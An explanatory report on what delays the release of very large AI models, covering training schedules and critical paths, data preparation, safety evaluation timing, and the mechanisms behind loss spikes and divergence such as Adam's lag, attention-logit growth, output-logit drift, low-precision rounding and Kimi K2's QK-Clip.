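# Training instability, data preparation and safety evaluation as causes of delay in very large AI models

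## How is a very large model built, and where can its schedule slip?

Very large AI models are often released weeks or months later than planned, and some are never released. Three of the causes are training runs that become unstable, training data that is insufficient, flawed or slow to prepare, and safety evaluation, in which developers test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. How much delay each one causes depends a good deal on when it occurs, because some parts of the work have to happen in a fixed order and others can be done at the same time.

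Most of these models are large language models, programs that write text or computer code by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's abilities come from its parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set during training. The largest models have a trillion or more parameters.

In each training step, the model predicts the next token at every point in a large batch of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. (A loss of 0.9 means, roughly, that the model gave the correct token a probability of 40%.) The training software then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to make small changes to the parameters, and a factor called the learning rate scales those changes. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, and the loss can jump if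 it is too high.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The largest went through 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each in its first stage of training alone. The software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, which is a copy of the model and the optimizer's state from which training can resume. When chips fail or the training loss behaves abnormally, engineers return to a checkpoint and lose the work done since.

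That model has about 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Parts of such a model consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, four of which process each token. Different tokens go to different experts, so a whole batch can use all 128. This design lets a developer add parameters without adding much computation per token.

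### From data to release

Developers start by preparing data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on training and testing that it published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes training data drawn from public web pages collected by a crawler, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models. The company then removes duplicates and filters what remains. Producing synthetic text can be a large job in itself. The K2 Team, for example, generated about 10 trillion tokens of it.

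Developers test their choices on small models before committing thousands of chips to one long run. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needs half the rate, and it used this rule to set the rate for its large runs. But Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that small models often score no better than chance on mathematics and code, which makes it hard to tell a good choice of data from a bad one. The team at the Allen Institute for AI had to design measures that detect differences at small scale.

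This exploration is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

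Pretraining is the long training run in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that it often takes months on tens of thousands of chips (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). The research group Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because starting later with better chips and methods would produce a better model.

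Mid-training follows pretraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase between pretraining and post-training, shorter than pretraining, that mixes general text with more specialised material such as code, mathematics and written instructions. Developers also use it to lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The K2 Team used it to extend its largest model's context window from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

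Post-training turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. It includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. Amodei called post-training "less of an exact science" than pretraining. Post-training is also growing. In a 2026 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that RL now brings the same kind of gains from scale that pretraining does.

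Early business partners then test the model, and the developer and outside specialists check it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. After that, engineers still have to get the model running efficiently for customers.

### A published calendar

Ettinger and colleagues are among the few developers who report how long each stage took. Their model has 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial models. It took about 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished version.

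| Stage of Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | Calendar time | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first part | 9.5 days | 512 |
| Pretraining, second part | 35 days | 1,024 |
| Mid-training | 1.5 days | two parallel runs of 512 |
| Extension of the context window | 1 day | 1,024 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 2 days | four parallel runs of 256 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | several days | 64 per run |
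| Reinforcement learning | 5 days | not given |

Those 56 days are counted from the start of training, so they exclude the months the team spent gathering data and working out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. They are the time a fairly smooth training run took once the plan was in place.

### What has to wait for what

Each training stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so pretraining, mid-training and post-training must run in order, and their combined length sets a minimum for the whole project. Much of the other work can overlap with training. A team can prepare post-training data while pretraining runs, or even change the pretraining data partway through, as the K2 Team did with its largest model after 210,000 steps.

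GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the auditors of the US Congress, defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. This path sets the project's finish date. An activity off the path has float, or slack, which is how long it can slip before the estimated finish date moves. A problem therefore delays a release only if later work must wait for a fix and the float has run out.

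In post-training, for example, the K2 Team used RL to train five separate versions of its largest model at the same time, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and then merged them in a few minutes. The team's timeline counts only the longest sequence of dependent steps, which took 4.7 days. A one-day delay to the slowest version would have extended this to 5.7 days, while the same delay to a version that finished early might have had no effect.

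Only part of safety evaluation is on the critical path, because much of the testing can overlap with training. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and outside evaluators test different versions, some trained against harmful behaviour and some not. But unless otherwise noted, the results in the system card come from the final snapshots, so that testing has to wait until those snapshots exist.

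### Wasted computing, lost days and missed dates

Accounts of delay often confuse three quantities: wasted computing time, which engineers count in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour); lost calendar time, or how many days a stage or release slips; and the gap between the release date a developer announced and the date the model came out.

Chip-hours are a poor guide to how many days a training stage will take. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small open model whose middle stage used about 12,000 chip-hours and took a week, because it ran on 64 chips. The 1,024 chips behind Olmo 3 would get through 12,000 chip-hours in half a day. A stage that needs little computing can also run late. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their model on pairs of answers, a full set of trial runs needed only about 18 hours, but the stage took several days because the cluster kept failing.

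An invented example shows all three quantities. Suppose a developer plans to spend 90 days on pretraining and mid-training with 10,000 chips. Post-training needs the resulting model and a set of practice tasks for RL, which another team will finish on day 100. Post-training then takes 30 days and final safety testing takes 20, so the release is planned for day 150. On day 60 the loss climbs and does not come back down, and the engineers return to a checkpoint from day 53. They lose 1.68 million chip-hours of work, and the model is ready on day 97 instead of day 90. The release stays on day 150 because post-training still has to wait until day 100 for the practice tasks.

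The accident used up seven of the run's ten days of float. A second lost week would make the model ready on day 104 and move the release to day 154, so two weeks of wasted computing would delay the release by four days. If training went perfectly but the practice tasks came a week late, the release would move by seven days, although hardly any computing would be wasted. If the company had told its customers to expect the model on day 160, they would not have noticed a delay in any of these cases.

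Developers can also change how much of the work they finish before release. The Olmo team released its model, then continued its best RL run for another 21 days to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1. Waiting for that version would have delayed the release by three weeks.

A slip is a missed date. A hold is when a developer keeps back a finished model or a planned run, and a pause is when it stops work already under way. A hold can happen without a slip. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. If a company has announced no date, outsiders may learn of such a delay only when someone at the company mentions it.

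### What outsiders can see

Measuring a delay properly requires the original plan. GAO expects a federal programme to keep a baseline schedule and report progress against it. Most AI developers publish no schedule, and many publish little about the work itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most secretive about training data, training computation and what happens to models after release. Stanford HAI, a research institute, noted in its account of the index that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

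Even the dates that companies publish can leave a model's schedule unclear. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the system card is dated September 1, 2026, so at most three months separate the newest data from the release. Pretraining may have been quick, or Anthropic may have added recent text at a late stage to a model it had pretrained earlier. The dates are consistent with both explanations, which imply very different schedules.

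The evidence on delays comes in three kinds, and the most reliable is the open training record. The K2 Team published the logs of its runs along with 380 checkpoints, so anyone can count the interruptions. But such records come from models much smaller than the largest commercial ones, and they document chip use better than the waits in between. The *K2-Horizon* timeline omits the gaps between stages, when the team was preparing data, running trials or waiting for chips. A project can lose weeks in those gaps without wasting any computing.

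Company statements rank next. A company knows its own schedule, but it chooses what to disclose and usually discloses it late. Formal documents deserve more trust than remarks in interviews, and filings for a stock market listing deserve the most, because false figures in them carry legal risk. Denain and Wu took their spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from such filings. A statement is better evidence that a delay happened than of why, because some explanations flatter a company more than others.

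Reports from anonymous sources come last. They are often the only evidence of an internal deadline, but readers cannot check them, and a source may know only about one team's problems. They are more credible when outlets with separate sources agree, or when the company later confirms them. It also helps to separate what a news story establishes from the context it adds. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported that a model due in 2024 no longer had a date, and set this beside reported delays and disappointing results at OpenAI and Google. The interview behind the story supports the claim about the date, since Amodei declined to give one and said that the plan was still to have the model. He did not say what was holding it up.

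## What makes the training loss spike or diverge?

Training becomes unstable when the optimizer's changes to the parameters raise the loss instead of lowering it. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. Many spikes subside within a dozen or so steps and do almost no harm. A divergence is more serious because the loss does not come back down until engineers intervene, as in the invented example of the 90-day run. Divergences can develop in a few steps or build up over most of a run.

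Researchers have found several mechanisms that make the training loss spike or diverge. They start in different parts of the model, and a change that prevents one often has no effect on the others.

### Steps that overshoot

The simplest way to raise the loss is to take too large a step. Suppose the loss depends on a single parameter θ and equals ½λθ², which is a bowl with its lowest point at zero. The curvature is λ, and a larger λ means steeper walls. The gradient is λθ, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ. The size of θ therefore shrinks when ηλ is below 2 and grows when it is above 2. With λ = 1 and η = 0.5, θ halves at every step and approaches zero. With λ = 1 and η = 2.5, θ goes from 1 to −1.5 and then to 2.25, so each step ends higher up the opposite wall.

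A real model has billions of parameters, and its loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. Training can go slightly past the boundary in the sharpest directions without harm. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer (the network design behind most large language models) with plain gradient descent. Several curvatures were 5% to 14% above the boundary, but the curvature along the steps training took stayed at the boundary. An alarm based only on the sharpest curvature would therefore go off too often.

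### Adam's lag

Most developers train large language models with the optimizer Adam or a variant of it, and Adam can take steps that are too large even when the learning rate looks safe. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. With β₁ = 0.9, m covers roughly the last 10 gradients, and with β₂ = 0.999, v covers roughly the last 1,000. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in training. Dividing by √v gives every parameter a step of about the same length, whether its gradients are usually large or small.

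Steps can become too large when a gradient grows faster than v adjusts. Suppose one parameter's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time. Then m and √v are both 0.01, and each step equals the learning rate. If the gradient jumps to 1, m becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. With β₂ = 0.999, v becomes about 0.0011 and its square root about 0.033, so the step is 0.109 / 0.033, or about 3.3 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, v becomes about 0.050 and its square root about 0.22, so the step is about 0.5 times the learning rate.

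If the gradient stays at 1, the difference widens. With β₂ = 0.999, the update grows to about 6.6 times the learning rate by the twelfth step, because m adjusts to the new gradient much faster than v does. With β₂ = 0.95, the update never exceeds about 1.1 times the learning rate.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that this lag can cause spikes even on the simple bowl above, where the curvature never changes. As θ approaches the bottom, its gradients shrink and so does v, which makes the effective learning rate η/√v grow. Averaging the gradient raises the stability limit from 2 to 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 38 when β₁ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In their runs, the effective learning rate climbed to about 38, and then the loss spiked. In one run the spike began at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845, although the gradients were already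 growing. Then v rose, which shortened the steps and let the loss recover. With much faster averages (β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5), the loss oscillated but did not spike.

They then changed β₂ in real language models. A model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, spiked repeatedly at β₂ = 0.999 and less often at lower values. This is experimental evidence, but their mathematical proof covers only a single parameter, and they did not track curvature in models much above 200 million parameters. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) reports the same pattern in models trained on images and text. Fast spikes arose when v was out of date in the early layers, and were more common in larger models and rarer with a lower β₂.

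How low β₂ must be to avoid large spikes depends on the task and on β₁. In *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) trained six small models with many combinations of β₁ and β₂. In all six, a nearly straight line along which 1 − β₂ is proportional to 1 − β₁ separated the runs with large spikes from the calm ones. For a small transformer that learned division modulo 53, their fitted line puts the boundary at a β₂ of about 0.73 when β₁ is 0.9, so a β₂ of 0.95 would still be on the side with large spikes.

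The loss also has a more complicated shape than a bowl. When Tang and colleagues measured it just before a spike, they found a narrow, nearly flat region around the minimum and a much steeper wall beyond it. In the division model, a typical step was about as long as the flat region was wide. This shape arises naturally when a model is already confident in its predictions, so a run can become less stable as the model improves. The shape of the loss and the lag in v probably act together, and Bai and colleagues say that separating their contributions in large models is still an open problem.

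### Updates that lose the direction of descent

A β₂ of 0.95 did not keep Meta's largest run of the time stable. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) studied four models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters, all trained with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The two smallest models had no explosive spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate instabilities, and the 546-billion-parameter model had many prominent spikes.

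Their explanation starts in the early layers of a large model, where gradients can almost vanish, falling below ε. The ε in the denominator then makes the updates tiny, and the parameters of those layers practically stop moving. Very large models also train on very large batches, which average out most of the difference between one batch and the next, so a layer that is barely moving receives nearly the same gradient at every step.

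When a gradient repeats, m/√v is close to +1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, as in the worked example before the jump. The steps remain small while the gradients stay below ε. When an unusual batch pushes the layer's gradients above ε, all its parameters move by about a full learning rate at once. The update keeps the sign of each gradient but not its size, so parameters that matter a great deal move no further than those that hardly matter. Molybog and colleagues argue that such an update is almost uncorrelated with the direction of descent. The update damages the layer, the next gradient is larger still, and the loss rises sharply. Training can recover once the gradients vary from step to step again.

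Molybog and colleagues' argument holds only if gradients are very uneven across parameters. Its weak step is the claim that, in many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs, which is true only if a few entries dominate. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so an update made of signs still points mostly downhill.

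The measurements are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In the 546-billion-parameter model, four layers had gradients well below ε, and gradients in the early layers surged one step before the loss did. The larger models had layers whose updates clustered around two opposite values, but the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models did not. However, these clusters sometimes appeared and disappeared without a spike, and Molybog and colleagues could not explain why the loss recovers from some spikes and not from others. They also wrote that confirming Adam's role would require similar runs with a different optimizer.

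*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested one link in this chain and found that gradients shrink towards ε as models and learning rates grow. In a model with 4.8 billion parameters and a very high learning rate, lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and stopped the gradients from collapsing, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge. Bai and colleagues, however, removed a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1 just as the spike began. Both results make sense because a larger ε shortens every step, which helps when steps are too long but hurts when they are already too short. Neither experiment tested the chain reaction itself.

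### Gradients that grow between layers

The worked example began with a jump in the gradient but did not explain it. In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in how a transformer connects its layers.

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then applies a function f to a normalised copy of its input x and adds the result to x, so its output is x + f(LN(x)). LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a standard size. The path that carries x through unchanged is called the residual connection, or shortcut. During training, the gradient travels backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by some factor.

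Takase and colleagues derived an upper limit on this factor. For the part of a layer that processes each token separately, the limit is

1 + C · σ₁σ₂ / σₓ

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the layer's two sets of weights, σₓ is the typical size of the numbers on the shortcut, and C depends on the layer's width. The size σₓ appears in the denominator because normalisation magnifies small numbers, and it magnifies their gradients along with them. Small excesses add up quickly across a deep model: a hundred factors of 1.01 multiply a gradient by 2.7, and a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply it by almost 14,000.

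A common way to set a model's starting values makes the weights small, which helps stability, but it also makes the embeddings small. Their typical size is √(2/(5d)), where d is the length of the embedding, or about 0.01 for d = 4,096. Multiplying the embeddings by √d raises this to 0.63. The original transformer of 2017 included this multiplication, but later software dropped it. Normalising the embeddings has a similar effect.

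In tests on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the loss spiked with the standard setup and with a popular remedy that only reduces the gradients reaching the embeddings. It did not spike in models with rescaled or normalised embeddings. Takase and colleagues then trained models with 13 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps and they had to stop the run, while the model with rescaled embeddings trained normally. At 0.0001, both models finished with about the same quality, but the rescaled model did better at the higher rate.

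This is strong evidence, because Takase and colleagues changed one feature of a fairly large model at an ordinary learning rate, and the divergence disappeared. The theory behind it is less conclusive, because the formula only sets an upper limit on the factor, without showing that the factor reaches it, and assumes that the model's numbers are normally distributed. Takase and colleagues do not claim a complete cure and recommend combining their conditions with other methods.

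### Growth of the attention logits

Some failures develop inside the attention layers, through which a transformer draws on other tokens in the text. For each token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The attention logit between tokens i and j is

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₕ

where dₕ is the length of the two lists. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the results are positive weights that add up to one. Logits of 0 and 1 give weights of 27% and 73%. Logits of 0 and 10 put more than 99.99% of the weight on one token.

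If the logits grow into the thousands, each token attends to a single other token, and small changes in the parameters hardly affect the attention weights until attention suddenly switches to a different token. A logit is a product of a query and a key, so doubling both quadruples it. Dehghani and colleagues saw this growth while training an image model with 22 billion parameters. They applied layer normalisation to the queries and keys before multiplying them, which is now called query-key normalisation. It gives every query and key a length of √dₕ, so no logit can exceed √dₕ, which is about 11 when dₕ is 128. Many versions add an adjustable scale, which changes this limit. QK-Clip instead shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys when a logit gets too large.

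Few researchers can afford to repeat a failed run on thousands of chips, so Wortsman and colleagues tried to reproduce the failure in small transformers. They trained them for 100,000 steps at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, and at the high end the attention logits grew and the loss diverged, as in much larger models. Without query-key normalisation, larger models failed at lower learning rates, but a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at 0.3 when normalisation was used. A longer warm-up, the initial period when engineers gradually raise the learning rate, also made the models less sensitive to the choice of learning rate.

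Two further experiments strengthen the case that large attention logits cause divergence. Every run in which the largest logit passed about 10,000 had diverged. Wortsman and colleagues extended the trend from smaller models to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that line at a learning rate of 0.01, and when they trained the model, it diverged. They also forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen sizes. Its loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention layers, so large attention logits are harmful in themselves and not just a symptom of some other fault.

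In these experiments, Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not the fast spikes that Adam's lag can cause. Normalising the queries and keys does not make v respond faster.

### Drift in the output logits

The last layer of a language model produces one output logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. With logits yᵢ, the probability of token i is e^yᵢ / Z, where Z is the sum of e^yⱼ over the whole vocabulary. In some of the small models that Wortsman and colleagues trained, these logits became very negative towards the end of training, and the loss then diverged. The team that trained PaLM, a Google language model, had already met this problem at large scale and added a penalty to the loss:

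λ log²Z

Engineers call the penalty z-loss and usually set its weight, λ, to 0.0001. If all the logits in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens are zero, log Z is about 10.8 and the penalty is about 0.01. If they all fall to −1,000, log Z is about −989 and the penalty is about 98, far more than the loss. Z-loss prevented this divergence in the small models. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, also helped the larger ones.

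The drift comes from how Adam updates the last layer, where each token in the vocabulary has its own row of parameters. If h is the layer's input, the gradient for row i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of token i and yᵢ is now 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the gradients are −0.3h, 0.2h and 0.1h. The gradients always add up to zero because the probabilities and the yᵢ values each add up to one. Plain gradient descent therefore raises some logits and lowers others without changing their average.

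Adam divides each row's gradient by a different √v. If the three gradients had been steady for a while, the updates would be +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) finds that v varies with how common a token is, so Adam scales up the updates for rare tokens and the sum is no longer zero. Over many steps, the average logit drifts. The paper's remedy, Coupled Adam, uses one average of v for the whole vocabulary, so the updates add up to zero again. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a more direct method, μ-centering, which subtracts the average row from every row after each step.

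It is puzzling that these remedies are needed, because in exact arithmetic a drift in the average logit would have no effect. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies each e^yᵢ and Z by e^c. These factors cancel, so the probabilities, the loss and its gradients stay the same.

### Rounding errors and late failures

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, October 2026) traced loss spikes to the rounding in computer arithmetic. Most large training runs multiply in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight bits of precision. The gaps between the numbers it can represent grow with their size. For numbers from 2^e up to 2^(e+1), the gap is 2^(e−7), so it is about 0.008 between 1 and 2 and rises to 2 between 256 and 512.

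Two logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. Subtracting 257 from both should leave the probabilities unchanged, but bfloat16 cannot represent −257 and rounds it to −256. Both logits become −256, and both probabilities become 50%. Standard softmax software first subtracts the largest logit, but this can't restore the difference between the two logits that rounding has already removed. Chen and colleagues found that the relative error grows with the ratio of the average logit's magnitude to the spread of the logits around it.

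They trained models with between 28 million and 1.4 billion parameters and focused on a failure they call a time-bomb spike, in which the loss looks healthy for most of the run, then starts to rise and never recovers. To produce such failures, they trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about 240 tokens per parameter. That is 12 times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of computing. Two of these runs followed almost the same path for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate began to get steadily worse.

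The study's central experiment changed only the precision of the last layer. Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 570 per parameter, from five random starting points. For the last layer, they used 32-bit numbers, bfloat16 multiplication with weights stored in 32 bits (the usual arrangement in large runs), or bfloat16 for both multiplication and storage. The table gives the number of runs that failed late at each peak learning rate. A dash means they reported no result.

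| Precision of the last layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| bfloat16 multiplication, 32-bit storage | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| bfloat16 multiplication and storage | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At a rate of 0.1, the runs with bfloat16 storage failed earliest. The output logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but those runs stayed stable. Logit growth therefore caused failure when combined with lower precision, but not on its own. Chen and colleagues recalculated the logits in 32 bits during the bfloat16 runs and found that the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

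Their remedy is to train the last layer using SGD with momentum and the rest of the model using AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. SGD with momentum uses a running average of the gradient, as Adam does, but does not divide it by √v, so the updates still add up to zero. In the late-failure experiments with 28-million-parameter models, this change, z-loss and μ-centering each prevented the divergence and kept the rounding error small. Computing the last layer in 32 bits also works, but it is slow and doubles the memory needed for the output logits.

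SGD with momentum stayed stable over the widest range of learning rates. In separate tests on fast spikes, Chen and colleagues trained 404-million-parameter models at a peak learning rate of 0.3. The final loss was 3.2 with SGD on the last layer, compared with 6.6 with z-loss, 7.1 with μ-centering and 28 with AdamW alone. But in a 162-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.1, AdamW did slightly better, and when the last layer was also stored in bfloat16, SGD ended with a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies. SGD also needs an unusually slow average, with a momentum constant of 0.99 instead of 0.9.

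At the peak of one fast spike in the same study, the model should have completed "Command" to make "Commandery". Instead, it gave a logit of 782 to the unrelated fragment "ible", and the loss on that prediction was 610. When Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of the context with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. Skipping the batches that set off such spikes only postponed them, which suggests that the problem lay in the parameters or in the optimizer's averages. Fast spikes largely disappeared when the normalisation layers had adjustable scales, as they do in many modern models, but the late failures still occurred.

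Rounding errors in the last layer may not be the only numerical cause. Chen and colleagues also tried a corrected softmax that avoids certain rounding errors in the gradients. It delayed the failures when the last layer used bfloat16 storage, but all five runs still diverged. With 32-bit storage, none diverged within the 16 billion tokens, although the rounding error kept growing.

The main doubt is whether runs at normal settings fail in this way. Chen and colleagues used high learning rates to provoke the failures, and say their findings may not fully apply to larger models. Their rate of 0.1 is about 5,000 times the rate Meta used for its 546-billion-parameter model, and even small models normally train at far lower rates. They also used small batches and no weight decay, both of which make the failure happen sooner.

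The long training resembles practice. The largest K2-Horizon model saw about 15 trillion tokens in its first stage, which is about 40 for each of its parameters, or more than 600 for each parameter it uses on a given token. A failure late in such a run would delay a project especially badly. The early part of the run would show no sign of it, and if the drift had been building up for weeks, the latest checkpoints would already contain it.

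### Intervention, correlation and the largest runs

The evidence is strongest where researchers changed one thing and the instability went away, but most of these tests used models far smaller than those whose delays are reported in the news. For each mechanism, the table lists the largest language model in which the researchers above tested it by changing something.

| Mechanism | What researchers changed | Largest model |
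|---|---|---|
| Lag in Adam's average v | β₂ | 187 million parameters |
| Vanishing gradients in early layers | ε, which tests only one link | 4.8 billion |
| Small embeddings | Size of the embeddings | 13 billion |
| Growth of attention logits | Query-key normalisation | 4.8 billion |
| Drift in output logits | z-loss, μ-centering, SGD on the last layer | 1.4 billion |
| Rounding in the last layer | Numerical precision | 28 million |

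The evidence for the 546-billion-parameter model is only correlational. Molybog and colleagues observed which changes came before the spikes, but they did not train a second model of that size without the suspected cause, which could have cost as much as the original run. The smaller experiments show that these mechanisms can make training fail, but not which of them caused the instability in a particular large run.

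No single theory explains all the loss spikes in large training runs. Tang and colleagues write that the causes depend on the training regime, and evidence from the remedies supports this. The models of Chen and colleagues already had query-key normalisation, a β₂ of 0.95 and a cap on the overall size of the gradient, but they still diverged through the last layer.

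## Why does instability return as models grow?

Engineers can show that a remedy works only in the settings where they tried it, and developers change those settings with almost every new model. They may adopt a new optimizer or a lower-precision number format, divide the model into more experts, train on twice as much text, or hold the learning rate at its peak for longer. Any of these changes can undo an earlier remedy or cause a new kind of failure. Size itself also matters. Wortsman and colleagues found that, without query-key normalisation, larger models failed at lower learning rates than smaller ones. But developers rarely change only the size, so it is hard to tell from the record of a large run which change caused a failure.

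### A new optimizer: Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI met this problem while preparing Kimi K2, an MoE model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes training on 15.5 trillion tokens with the Muon optimizer, which had produced better models than AdamW in the company's earlier tests with the same data and compute.

Muon updates each matrix of parameters as a whole. Any matrix acts along a set of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. An update from Adam usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon keeps the directions of the averaged gradient but makes all the strengths equal, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become 1.

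The Kimi Team first tried plain Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters, and the largest attention logits quickly passed 1,000. In the team's experience, logits this large usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence, and they occur less often with AdamW. The team hypothesizes that an update of equal strength in every direction is more likely to line up with a direction in which the weights are already strong, and to strengthen it further. The effect compounds in attention because growth in the query weights multiplies growth in the key weights.

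The existing remedies were unsuitable for Kimi K2. Capping the logits directly does not stop the queries and keys from growing. Query-key normalisation requires the full keys, but Kimi K2 stores keys in compressed form to save memory and never builds them in full when answering users.

The team therefore invented QK-Clip. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own queries and keys, and QK-Clip treats each head separately. After every training step, the software checks S_max, the largest logit that the head produced in that batch. If S_max is above a limit τ, which the team set to 100, the software multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by

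√(τ / S_max)

Suppose a head's largest logit is 400. Then τ/S_max is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, which halves both sets of weights. The same inputs would now give a largest logit of 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100. Kimi K2 needs one exception because all the heads in a layer share the part of each key that encodes the token's position. The software leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full 0.25, which has the same effect on the logit.

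Kimi K2 has 3,904 attention heads, 64 in each of its 61 layers. During the first 70,000 training steps, 12.7% of them (about 500) went over the limit at least once. No head did after that, so QK-Clip made no further changes. The team published an unsmoothed loss curve covering every step except the very beginning, and it has no spikes.

This is good evidence that QK-Clip controls the logits, but it does not prove that Kimi K2 would have failed without it. The team did not report a second full run for comparison. During training, the largest logits climbed quickly to 100 and settled below it only after about 30% of the steps, so the limit was clearly restraining their growth. But the blog post *QK Clip* points out that runaway logits sometimes only waste an attention head. QK-Clip seems harmless, since a much stricter limit of 30 made almost no difference to the loss in a model with 3 billion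 parameters.

Other developers can now use this remedy from the start. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a widely used training library that includes Muon with QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that another model's developers adopted the same limit of 100 for their main training run but doubled it to 200 for training on long texts.

### Smaller number formats

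Because chips can multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, developers have a strong reason to move from bfloat16 to 8-bit formats, known as FP8. An 8-bit number covers only a narrow range, so microscaling formats such as MXFP8 give every block of 32 numbers a shared scale, which is always a power of two.

Su, Kwun and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute trained nearly 1,000 language models, with about 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, for *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025). All the bfloat16 runs converged, but some runs with microscaling formats diverged and never recovered, mainly those with larger models and longer training. In a plain-language account of the same work, Anand and Su (2025) wrote that every combination of formats they tried eventually became unstable.

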